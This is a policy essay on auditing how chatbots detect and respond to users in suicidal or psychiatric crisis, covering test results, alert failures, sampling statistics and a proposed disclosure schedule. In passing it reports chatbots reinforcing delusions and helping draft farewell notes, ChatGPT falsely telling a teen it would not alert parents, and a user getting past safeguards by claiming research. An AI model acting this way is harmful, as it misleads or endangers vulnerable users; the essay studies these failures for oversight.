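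### Tests from ordinary accounts

For its October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August 18 launch and half after. Three psychiatrists who treat children and adolescents decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT suggested a hotline, a medical or mental health professional, or a general medical service in 74% of those cases. The other 26% are the basis for the institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four.

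The figure was 77% before the launch, and with 201 prompts a three-point drop could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is probably a real change. But the institute can't show that the teen mode caused it, because it ran the two rounds one after the other and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, in the middle of the second round.

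The results behind the average also vary widely by condition. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some resource 88% of the time in both rounds. On psychosis, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 64% to 32%, and on mania it fell from 25% to zero. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one.

Some of the misses depend on the scoring rules. A reply that only urged the teenager to tell a trusted adult counted as a miss, though clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether it is a failure. ChatGPT recommended a trusted adult more often after the launch (94%) than before it (87%). The institute didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, which is a weakness in a test that depends on their judgment. Even so, 88% on suicide and self-harm is below the 95% minimum that Common Sense Media's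 *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets for detecting clear crisis disclosures.

The institute separately tested parental alerts. Its staff played four invented teenagers who were suicidal, hurting themselves or struggling with an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The test used more than a dozen new linked accounts and produced no alerts.

Two older accounts did produce two alerts each, after weeks of testing on many conditions. On the account from before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other came three days after it. On the later account, both came within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent who read one in the morning wouldn't have known whether the danger was current.

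### What the missing alerts prove

Suppose exactly 12 of the new accounts were working properly and each had the same chance, *p*, of producing an alert. The chance that none of them produces an alert is (1 − *p*)¹². If *p* is 22%, this is about 5%, so the test can't rule out an alert rate as high as 22% at the usual 95% standard of evidence. Even 22% would be terrible, so the test is strong evidence that parents can't rely on the alerts, but it doesn't show that alerts never work on new accounts.

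The calculation also assumes that the accounts were independent, but they weren't fully independent because the testers used only four characters. If the system treats every conversation with the same character alike, there were effectively only four tests, and the upper limit rises to about 53%.

OpenAI says alerts take about three hours to start working on newly linked accounts. The institute had linked some of its accounts more recently than that, so those alerts may not have been ready. If only five of the 12 accounts had been linked for long enough, the upper limit would be 45%. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the result considerably but doesn't refute it. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, so parents couldn't have known about it either.

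OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders on August 18 but didn't switch them on until September 10. Any test before then would have found no alerts, though it would still have shown that the announcement was premature.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. That is possible, but the older accounts also had many more chances to trigger an alert. They received 792 messages that warranted a crisis resource and produced four alerts, or about one per 200 messages. If the 12 new accounts had each received 30 such messages and triggered alerts at the same rate, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing none. This comparison is rough because many of the 792 messages concerned conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, and the messages on the new accounts were more explicit. A better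 test would link two groups of accounts for the same length of time, give one a month of homework questions and the other a month of sensitive conversations, and then have testers make the same disclosure on both.

### Settling the dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI and the institute could resolve most of their disagreement by publishing a few more facts.

| Disputed point | What the institute could publish | What OpenAI could publish |
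|---|---|---|
| Whether alerts were active on the test accounts | When it linked each account and when each disclosure began | When alerts became active on each account |
| Whether the system detected the crisis | Its transcripts, with the most dangerous details removed | The classifier's scores and any reviewer's decision |
| Whether alerts depend on an account's history | Results from matched new and old accounts | Whether the rules for alerts use past conversations |
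| How often alerts work for real teenagers | Nothing, since it has no access to their conversations | The share of serious disclosures on linked accounts that led to an alert, from a random sample |

OpenAI can't cite privacy to withhold the records of the test accounts, because the teenagers are invented and the testers could consent to publication. It might not want to reveal exact scores, but it could at least say whether its classifier missed the conversations, a reviewer rejected them or the alert failed to go out, since each fault needs a different fix.

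The two sides also disagree about age prediction. Testers posing as young teenagers spent seven days on accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 prompts, some of which gave their age as 13. ChatGPT never moved them into the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime. The test was too short to disprove this. OpenAI could publish how long the system takes to identify teenagers whose age it later confirms, and parents could decide whether two weeks is acceptable.

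Outside testers also need permission to do this work. A company can treat their messages about self-harm as a breach of its terms and close their accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying they had broken its privacy rules. A lab that wants outside checks can promise not to ban or sue people who test its crisis handling in good faith.

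### Clinicians' tests and the developer interface

The clinician-founded company mpathic uses clinicians more extensively. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide for mpathic's benchmark, each 10 to 15 turns long. Of the six leading models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

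The models did better when the risk was explicit than when the person only hinted at it, and worse on eating disorders than on suicide. GeekWire reports that they generally avoided harm but that their replies fell short of clinicians' standards. A lab that publishes only its rate of harmful replies would not reveal that shortfall. Both models are now out of date, so their scores matter less than the difference between avoiding harm and helping.

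The labs pay mpathic to improve their models, and mpathic (2026) discloses that it works directly with them. This relationship gives mpathic a reason to grade its customers' models leniently, and also a reason to find problems it can sell a solution to. Other researchers would find its results easier to trust if they could regrade the conversations.

Many outsiders test models through the developer interface because it lets them run thousands of conversations automatically. This is a reasonable way to study what the model writes, but it bypasses much of the product. A tester who sends a suicidal message this way can't learn whether a ChatGPT user would have seen a hotline banner, or whether a reviewer would have seen the conversation or a parent received an alert. Tests on consumer accounts cover these things, but they are slow and can't reach older models that the company has removed from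 its app.

### Tests with the labs' help

In August 2026, Transluce published a much larger study, with the cooperation of three labs. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which over 30 clinical experts had helped define and validate. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The effect of the others, such as helping with a short story that may be about the user's own suicide, is less clear.

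Newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it directly. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But many models still helped when the user presented a crisis as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* reports that helpful and harmful behaviours increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may recommend support and also write the note, and a test that only checks for a hotline number would pass that reply.

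The labs gave Transluce data and access that outsiders couldn't have got for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real conversations over a set period and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its invented users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access so that it could compare their consumer apps with their developer interfaces. It found that, apart from their banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the developer interfaces.

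That second finding is useful to outsiders with limited budgets. If the app's replies are about as safe as the interface's, cheap automated tests run through the interface are a fair guide to what the model writes in the app, though not to its alerts and human review. The finding also undercuts a defence that labs might use against critics, that the finished product is much safer than the bare model.

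Transluce still can't say how often replies fail in live use, because it chose many of its invented users as difficult cases. The usage patterns may also miss some users, because the labs produced them by scanning their own conversations with software that may not recognise every way of talking about suicide. Outsiders have to look at the raw conversations to find those users.

To let others check its work, Transluce released the transcripts, more than a million judging results, and a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. It also published a template of its contracts with the three labs and a disclosure of its working conditions that follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. Any evaluator who accepts a lab's help should do the same, because readers need to know whether the lab could delay or veto the results.

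### Audits of internal records

California's legislature removed independent audits from SB 243 before passing it, so the best existing example of an audit requirement is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met each of its duties under the law and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The company must publish the report but can remove confidential information.

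Since October 2025, the same law has let researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data on "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. Applicants must disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A company can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

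A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that researchers get it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public. It is also unclear how far the law applies to chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission began considering whether to supervise it as a very large search engine. Even if it does, rules written for search engines and social media may not cover private conversations about suicide.

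An audit can also confirm that a figure is accurate without showing that it is useful. In 2022, Meta published an assessment by the accounting firm EY of its content moderation figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to its stated criteria, and that they were fairly stated in all material respects. This was worth knowing because few platforms had let anyone check such figures. But EY did not judge whether Meta had chosen the right criteria. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech could pass the same assessment, even though it was above 90% while the company acted on only a few percent of the hate speech on the platform.

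An auditor of crisis figures has to check what a lab leaves out. She also has to get the data herself, because even an honest lab can hand over incomplete data by mistake. In 2021, Facebook apologised to researchers because a dataset it had given them omitted about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the mistake by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had published.

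Saltz and Leibowicz point to the nonprofit AVERI's 2026 framework for AI audits, which includes suicide among the harms to audit. Its four assurance levels range from AAL-1, where an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, to AAL-4, where the auditor checks continuously and has enough access to detect deception by the company. A lab that publishes audited crisis figures should state the level, because "audited" could otherwise mean a week of interviews or a year of unrestricted checks.

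### A procedure for auditing crisis figures

Suppose the invented service with 100 million weekly users claims that its classifier has a recall of 80%. The auditor first chooses a week that has already ended, so the company can't prepare for it. She then draws users from the full logs using random numbers she generates herself. To check that the logs are complete, she compares the number of users in them with a count from a separate system, such as server traffic.

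The auditor's own clinicians then read the conversations without seeing the classifier's flags or the company's labels. Rereading some of the company's sample would take less work, but it works badly when cases are rare. Suppose the company's clinicians read conversations from 100,000 unflagged users and found 30 missed cases. If the auditor rereads those of 5,000 of the other 99,970 users and finds nothing, the company could still have overlooked about 60 more cases, and the classifier's recall could be as low as 57%.

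A new sample gives a better answer. Suppose the auditor reads the conversations of 100,000 other unflagged users and finds 45 missed cases, which implies a recall of about 73%. This doesn't prove the company wrong, because its count of 30 also came from a sample, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Combining the two samples gives a recall of about 76%. But if the company had claimed 95%, the auditor would have expected about six missed cases, and finding 45 would clearly refute the claim. She can reduce the reading by using a second, looser classifier, as long as it is her own, because the company's might miss the same cases as the first.

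The next step is to plant test conversations in the live service. Testers write as users in crisis from ordinary-looking accounts, and the auditor records whether a banner appears, when a reviewer opens the case and whether an alert arrives. This is the only way to test the whole chain at once. The accounts should vary in age, history and location, and any linked accounts need enough time for alerts to become active. The company's staff shouldn't know which conversations are tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it ran.

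Planted conversations can also cause harm. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on an invented emergency while a real one waits, or call the police to a tester's home. One senior person at the company should hold a sealed list of the test accounts and be able to stop any contact with emergency services. The auditor can spread 300 tests over a month, about ten a day, and pause them when the queue is long. Reviewers should be told beforehand that such tests happen, and afterwards which cases were invented.

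Finally, the auditor checks the company's incident file for omissions and errors. She takes 20 cases from outside the company, such as lawsuits, news reports and complaints from families, and checks whether each is in the file and whether staff investigated it on time. If any are missing, the published number of incidents is too low. She then compares 20 reports from the file with the original logs, including the classifier's scores and the model version, to see whether the reports are accurate.

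The auditor's published report should give her own estimates beside the company's, each with a range. A single verdict on the whole disclosure would not distinguish a company whose recall figure is slightly off from one that has lost a sixth of its incidents. The report should also list anything the company refused to show her.

### Why 300 clean tests are needed

A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of handling 100 planted crises without a failure, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs to run enough tests that a system failing 1% of the time would probably fail at least once. At the usual 95% standard, that takes 299 tests, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

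If no test fails, an auditor can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests. The limit is about 1% with 300 tests and about 0.1% with 3,000. To support a rate below 1%, she needs 473 tests in total if she finds one failure and 628 if she finds two.

The auditor should decide the number of tests before she starts, and 299 may be a bad choice. A service with a true failure rate of 0.5% deserves to pass, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer. She also must not keep adding tests until the result looks good, because that makes it easier for a bad service to pass.

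All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the claim covers. Thirty scripts run ten times each are not 300 independent tests, and results from 300 plain statements of suicidal intent do not show how a model handles veiled ones. "Below 1%" is also a modest claim, because for a service with 150,000 people in crisis each week, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,500 failures.

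### What should stay confidential

The conversations themselves have the strongest case for secrecy. People tell chatbots about abuse, affairs and illnesses they have hidden from their families, and removing names often isn't enough to hide who they are. Labs should not publish real conversations with users in crisis unless those users agree, and even then labs should remove details about other people.

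Labs should also withhold small counts, but deleting a count isn't enough if readers can calculate it from other figures. If a lab reports 40 parental alerts in a small country and 37 for teenagers aged 16 and 17, anyone can work out that three involved younger children. The lab has to hide or merge a second number too. Statistics offices do this routinely, and software can check whether hidden counts can still be worked out.

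Labs can withhold from the public the exact classifier threshold, which is the score at which the system sends a flag. A parent wants to know how often the system misses a suicidal teenager and how often it raises a false alarm, and the threshold doesn't show either. An auditor does need the threshold, to confirm that the company used the same one all year and didn't lower it for the week of the audit.

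Some details could also put readers at risk. In a 2020 meta-analysis in *The BMJ*, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Most people who appear in incident reports aren't famous, so the effect of any one report is probably much smaller. But a lab loses little by leaving out the method, the place and the wording of any note, as the World Health Organization advises journalists to do.

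The same care applies to test results. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated crisis conversations written by professionals, includes transcripts in which a model validated someone's wish to die. These transcripts are available only under research terms, and the paper lists the categories of failure without quoting the harmful passages. The Youth AI Safety Institute was less careful. Its public assessment quotes some of its testers' most dangerous questions and describes how one invented teenager hides an eating disorder. It could have made the same criticisms of ChatGPT in general terms and given the full prompts to OpenAI and other researchers.

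### Evasion and the fear of being read

Labs may argue that outside checks will teach users to avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep thresholds private but a weak reason to withhold error rates. People already evade safeguards without published figures. Saltz and Leibowicz describe an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's protections while he was suicidal by pretending his questions were for research. Knowing that the classifier had a recall of, say, 80% wouldn't have helped him do this.

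The risk that people will stop confiding is more serious. Someone who fears forced hospitalisation may say nothing if she learns that an auditor could read her messages. She may not be reassured that the added risk to any one user is small. If an audit covers 100,000 of the service's 100 million weekly users, each has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and the lab's own reviewers may already read flagged conversations. A lab could measure the effect by announcing the audit in some randomly chosen regions first, then checking whether fewer users there mention suicide.

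A lab can't solve the problem by letting users believe that nobody will ever know what they said. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact the parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and parental alerts were on. A teenager who relied on that promise and then saw a parent get an alert would have good reason not to confide in ChatGPT again.

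The best compromise is to give different people different access.

| Who | What they can see | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Rates with their margins of error, grading rules, invented examples and summaries of incidents | None |
| Approved researchers | Records without names, and conversations from users who agreed to research | Ethical approval, a secure system and a check of all results before release |
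| Auditors and regulators | Random samples of full conversations, thresholds and incident files | Work on the lab's own systems, with a log of everything they open |

A secure research environment lets researchers analyse sensitive data without taking a copy. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying the health records of tens of millions of patients, also prevents researchers from seeing individual records. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. A lab could use the same approach to let outsiders count how many users saw three helpline banners in a week, or measure how long reviews took at night.

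To measure recall, clinicians have to read the conversations and decide whether each user was in crisis. They can do this on a locked-down computer, with names and places masked and no permission to copy anything. Masking will sometimes remove a clue, such as the name of a bridge, so the auditor should be able to request the original in doubtful cases.

### Whether a neutral body should hold the data

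Participants at the Partnership on AI workshop proposed that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations. The third party could compare labs by the same definitions and keep evidence that a lab would otherwise delete. The Center for Humane Technology acknowledges the privacy problems but argues that leaving the data solely with the companies is riskier.

This is hard to accept for a collection of every crisis conversation. A single breach could expose suicidal users of several chatbots at once, and American law generally doesn't give chat logs the protection it gives medical records held by doctors. Courts could also demand the data. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

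A smaller collection is easier to defend. The neutral body could hold only conversations that users had donated or that families had released after a death. Researchers could use these to build realistic tests, study how conversations go wrong and check whether new models repeat old mistakes, but not to estimate prevalence or recall, because donors aren't typical users. Auditors could instead measure recall inside each lab, using the donated conversations as a common set of examples to train their clinicians. This would make the labs' figures easier to compare without moving millions of private conversations.

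### Who pays for the checks

Nearly everyone who now checks how chatbots handle crises has some tie to the industry. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it assesses. It shows companies its findings before publication and corrects factual errors, but gives them no say over its conclusions. OpenAI hosted the Partnership on AI workshop in its New York office. These ties don't make the work wrong, and the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating despite them. But evaluators who will need a lab's money or access again have a reason to be lenient.

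The usual way to keep auditors independent is to ban conflicts of interest. Auditors under the Digital Services Act can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the client.

In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported good experimental evidence for a different arrangement. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the state's environmental regulator assigned the auditors instead, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

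AI labs could copy this without waiting for a law. Several of them could pay into a fund in proportion to their number of users, and a body that none of them controls could assign the auditors and set the fees. A second team would recheck part of each audit, perhaps 50 of the planted conversations and a few hundred of the clinicians' labels. Smaller companies would face the same tests. The hardest part may be finding auditors, because few people understand both suicide risk and chatbot logs, and many of those who do already work for the labs or consult for them. For the first few years, auditors who have worked for a rival lab and disclose it may be more useful than auditors who have never worked for any lab.

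## Comparing the reporting models and setting a disclosure schedule

An auditor can only check figures that a lab has defined and agreed to report. Transparency reports, medical device surveillance and model cards each include some of the figures a lab needs to report about users in crisis, but all three have the same gap.

### What each form of reporting covers

| | Transparency report | Post-market surveillance | Model card |
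|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Posts found, removed and restored | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Test scores |
| What triggers a report | The end of a period | An event the maker learns of | The release of a model |
| How often | Yearly, or every six months for the largest platforms in the EU | Within 2 to 30 days of an event, plus periodic summaries in the EU | Once per release |
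| Who reads it | The public, regulators and researchers | Regulators; anyone can search most American reports | Customers, researchers and journalists |
| Who checks it | Paid outside auditors for the EU's largest platforms | Regulators, who can inspect the maker's files | Usually nobody, though outsiders can repeat some tests |
| Penalty for a false report | In the EU, up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the reporting rules | In the US, a misleading report can be a federal crime | Rarely a specific one; consumer law forbids deceptive claims |
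| What it cannot show | What the platform missed, unless it also samples for that | How common the harm is | What happens after release |

A lab can base its reporting of flags, banners and alerts on the counts in transparency reports, and its reporting of deaths and outages on the device rules. Model cards are the right place to describe how the model replies under stated conditions.

None of the three reporting models reliably covers the people a service misses. They mostly start from something the company already knows about, such as a post its software found, a complaint it received or a question its testers thought of. Someone who hints at suicide while asking for help with a cover letter, gets a reply only about the letter and closes the app appears in none of them. The three models also leave out how often replies fail in live use and whether an intervention helped anyone.

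The penalty for a misleading model card is more serious than it appears in the table. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. New Mexico's attorney general brought that case without a special reporting law. But proving that a company misstated a defined figure is easier than proving that it misled people by calling a product safe.

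### The schedule

The schedule below has ten items. The estimates that need clinicians cover one week in each half-year. The auditor picks that week at random after it has ended. The last column marks the minimum for small companies, which can report their counts once a year.

| Item and definition | Unit | When | Who sees it | Check that could refute it | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
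| Protocol: the rules for detecting and helping users in crisis, and every change to them | Dated version | The day a change takes effect | Public; auditor also sees thresholds | Testers send messages the protocol covers and count the responses | Yes |
| Prevalence: users in crisis, including those the classifier missed | Distinct users per 10,000 active that week, by category | Twice a year | Public | Auditor's clinicians read a new random sample | No |
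| Flags: users the classifier flagged | Distinct users | Quarterly | Public | Auditor recounts from the full logs | Yes |
| Interventions by type: helpline messages, banners, switches of model, human reviews, alerts, emergency calls | Times used and distinct users; for alerts, also the accounts on which they worked and the number mistaken | Quarterly | Public | Planted conversations; helplines' own counts | Yes |
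| Recall and precision: the share of users in crisis who were flagged, and of flagged users who were in crisis | Percentages with 95% ranges, by category, age and language | Twice a year | Public; auditor sees the conversations | New samples of flagged and unflagged users | On test messages only |
| Live failure rate: users in crisis who got a poor or dangerous reply | Percentage of all users in crisis, by severity | Twice a year | Public; auditor sees the replies | Auditor's clinicians regrade replies, including those to missed users | No |
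| Review times: from the user's message until a reviewer opens the case, and until any alert arrives | Share within the target; time that covers 95% of cases | Quarterly | Public | Planted conversations with known sending times | If staff review cases |
| Test results: replies that pass a published rubric | Percentage, with the number of prompts | Each release or major update | Public; auditor sees hidden prompts | Outsiders run similar prompts on ordinary accounts | One shared test |
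| Incidents: deaths and serious injuries in which the service may have played a part, and malfunctions | One report per event, with totals twice a year | First report in 10 days, full report in 30; 2 days if others are in danger | Regulator; public gets a version that protects identities | Comparison with lawsuits, news and families' complaints | Yes |
| Audit findings: the auditor's estimates beside the company's, and anything it refused to show | Same units as the company's figures | Yearly | Public summary; regulator gets the rest | A second team repeats part of the audit | No |

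Labs should agree on a list of interventions and how to count them. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* sorts what companies do into six common types, and labs could start from those. A lab covered by SB 243 could then take its yearly count of referral notifications from the records it keeps for these counts.

### Small companies and other companies' models

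A small company has to read about as many conversations as a large one to estimate recall with the same precision. That precision depends mainly on how many missed cases clinicians find, and finding 30 means reading conversations from about 100,000 unflagged users, whether the service has 500,000 users or 100 million. The reading takes almost 1,700 hours, and the cost could easily ruin a start-up. A start-up can instead have clinicians write 300 messages, send them through its app and report how many the classifier flags. This test will reveal a classifier that barely works, though it won't measure recall in live use.

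The number of users is a convenient way to define "small". Virginia's bill SB 796, which the legislature referred for study in 2026, would have covered operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. This threshold would work badly for apps that people use because they are unwell. If 4% of an app's users are in crisis and its classifier finds 80% of them, clinicians need to read the conversations of only about 3,600 unflagged users to find 30 missed cases, which would take about 60 hours. Apps sold for mental health should therefore follow the whole schedule at any size.

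When an app runs on another company's model, the app company should report on the app's users, because it chooses the banner, writes the system prompt and usually knows who has an account. The model's supplier should report its tests, list the safeguards that come with the model and warn customers when one fails. Each company should tell the other about a death or serious injury within two days, and one joint report should name both companies so that nobody counts the case twice.

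This division matters because it can leave neither company responsible for a safeguard. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Meta offers developers who use its Llama models a separate safety model that recognises suicide and self-harm, but developers decide whether to turn it on. Meta can't see what happens in an app that runs a downloaded copy of Llama, so only the app's owner can count what happens there. After a death, the developer of a model and the company that deployed it could each blame the other unless the law clearly covers both, as JCOTS recommends for any new law in Virginia.

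### A filled-in page

This is how the invented service with 100 million weekly users might report on the first half of 2027. Its auditor picked the week of May 10.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Version 3. Since April 2 the classifier has also read the previous two hours of messages |
| Prevalence | 150,000 users, or 15 per 10,000 (range 14–16). Suicide 95,000; self-harm 30,000; psychosis 22,000; mania 15,000. Some users are in several groups |
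| Flags | 220,000 users. The classifier used before April 2 would have flagged 205,000 |
| Interventions | 310,000 banners to 220,000 users. 6,000 human reviews. 900 alerts to parents or trusted contacts, at least 110 of them mistaken; alerts worked on 5 million accounts. No emergency calls |
| Recall | 80% (74–86%). Suicide and self-harm 86% (79–91%); psychosis and mania 63% (49–77%). Too few cases to estimate by language |
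| Precision | 55% (51–58%) |
| Live failure rate | 5.6% of users in crisis got a poor reply (3–10%), down from 16% a year earlier. The rate was 2% for flagged users and 20% for missed ones. An AI judge also found three dangerous replies, which is a minimum |
| Review times | 90% within the 20-minute target; 95% within eight hours. All the late cases came in at night |
| Tests, model 4.2 | Difficult conversations of several turns: 97% passed on 200 published prompts, 88% on 800 hidden ones |
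| Incidents, January–June | 24 deaths and 31 serious injuries. Link to the service: probable 3, possible 17, unlikely 20, impossible to assess 15. Four malfunctions, the worst a six-hour classifier outage that missed about 4,300 people |
| Audit | Auditor's estimate of recall: 73% (67–79%). Banner shown in 288 of 300 planted conversations. 19 of 20 outside cases were in the incident file. The company refused no requests |

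This page shows what the company should fix first. It misses more than a third of users with signs of psychosis or mania, and it has too few reviewers at night. The range for the live failure rate is wide because clinicians found only 30 missed users and judged that six of them had received poor replies. With a range this wide, a change from 5.6% to 5% would deserve little weight. The company could narrow the range by reading more conversations.

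### The same page, written badly

The same company could publish this instead:

> We have shared crisis resources more than 8 million times this year, and our detection is over 99.8% accurate. Poor replies to users in crisis have fallen by 65%. Trained reviewers typically open cases within 20 minutes, and our latest model scored 97% on our crisis test. Nobody has confirmed that our service caused a death. Independent experts have examined our approach.

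Every sentence is true, so checking the facts won't expose the problem. A reader has to look for what each claim leaves out.

| Claim | How to spot the fault | What the full page shows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 million resources | It counts banners, so one person can appear many times | 220,000 users in a week, of whom 45% were not in crisis |
| Over 99.8% accurate | Crises are rare, so a classifier that never flagged anyone would be 99.85% accurate | Recall of 80% |
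| Poor replies down 65% | No rate before or after | A fall from 16% to 5.6% |
| Typically within 20 minutes | "Typically" leaves out the slowest cases | Eight hours to cover 95% of cases |
| 97% on a crisis test | No number of prompts, and no word on whether the model could have trained on them | 88% on hidden prompts |
| No confirmed death | Proof almost never exists | 20 deaths or injuries with a probable or possible link |
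| Independent experts | No name and no finding | The auditor's recall estimate of 73% |

The accuracy figure is the worst of these because it sounds the most scientific. The weak page also omits psychosis and mania, where the classifier does badly. Companies will probably favour this style if nobody tells them what to report. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes former OpenAI researcher Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

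### What others have asked for

Common Sense Media published Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* in August 2026, the day OpenAI announced the product. *What we still need to know* asks how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, how long notifications take, and how often the system fails to send one.

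Three of these fit the schedule easily. The number of linked accounts belongs beside the count of alerts, and the delay belongs under review times. To estimate missed alerts, clinicians can read a random sample of conversations from linked accounts and check whether each serious disclosure led to an alert. OpenAI has good reason to do this soon, because the institute's later tests produced no alerts on new accounts.

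The question about age is harder to answer. A lab can take accounts whose owners it later confirms are under 18 and report how many it had already recognised as minors, and how quickly. But this sample may miss the teenagers who hide their age best, because they may never confirm it. Labs that run a teen mode should add both figures to the schedule. For logged-out users, labs should report the number of conversations rather than users, because they often can't tell whether two conversations come from the same person.

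Several researchers want more access than the schedule gives the public. Stanford HAI (2025), commenting to the FDA with colleagues from Texas and Carnegie Mellon, asked for standardised reports that academics can use, covering which classifiers a company used and how it consulted clinicians. The group also wants labs to open an interface to the same version of the model that users get. If that interface returned any banner along with the reply, an outsider could test thousands of messages in a day without opening thousands of accounts. The group suggests that a trusted third party do the testing and points to the US standards agency NIST, which already tests companies' face recognition systems.

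Stanford HAI would also require companies to offer a separate, more tightly regulated version of their chatbots for therapy. That might help people who choose it, but many crises would happen outside it. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional conversations with chatbots. Its founder says only about 5% of them began with someone seeking therapy. People chose to send in these accounts, so the true share may differ, but a rule that applied only to therapy products would probably miss most such cases.

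*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) shows what outsiders can learn from full conversations. The study covers more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. In 69 messages, a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary users, since all 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong.

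Moore and colleagues mainly ask companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases as well as confirmed harm, through a secure repository. The schedule has no row for worrying conversations that ended well, which is a weakness because researchers need them to work out which warning signs matter. A lab could give approved researchers a random sample of these conversations under the access rules for sensitive data. Moore and colleagues also ask companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the outcome, which would stop a lab from announcing only the banner designs that worked.

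*An Echo Chamber of One*, a 2026 paper, suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator. Families could then report a chatbot to the regulator without going through the company, and the regulator could compare its own list of cases with the company's incident file. Without such a list, an auditor has to rely mainly on lawsuits and news stories.

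Virginia's other 2026 bill, HB 635, would have required disclosures close to several rows of the schedule, including quarterly public figures on how often a chatbot sent users to mental health resources, along with safety test findings and an anonymised catalogue of incidents. SB 796 would have given companies 15 days to tell the attorney general about a death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. Neither bill would have required an estimate of missed cases, according to JCOTS's summaries. The 42 state attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 wanted companies to notify users exposed to delusional or sycophantic replies, as they would after a data breach. A careful message might help someone who is still deluded, but it might also frighten them, so clinicians should test the wording first.

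### What it would cost

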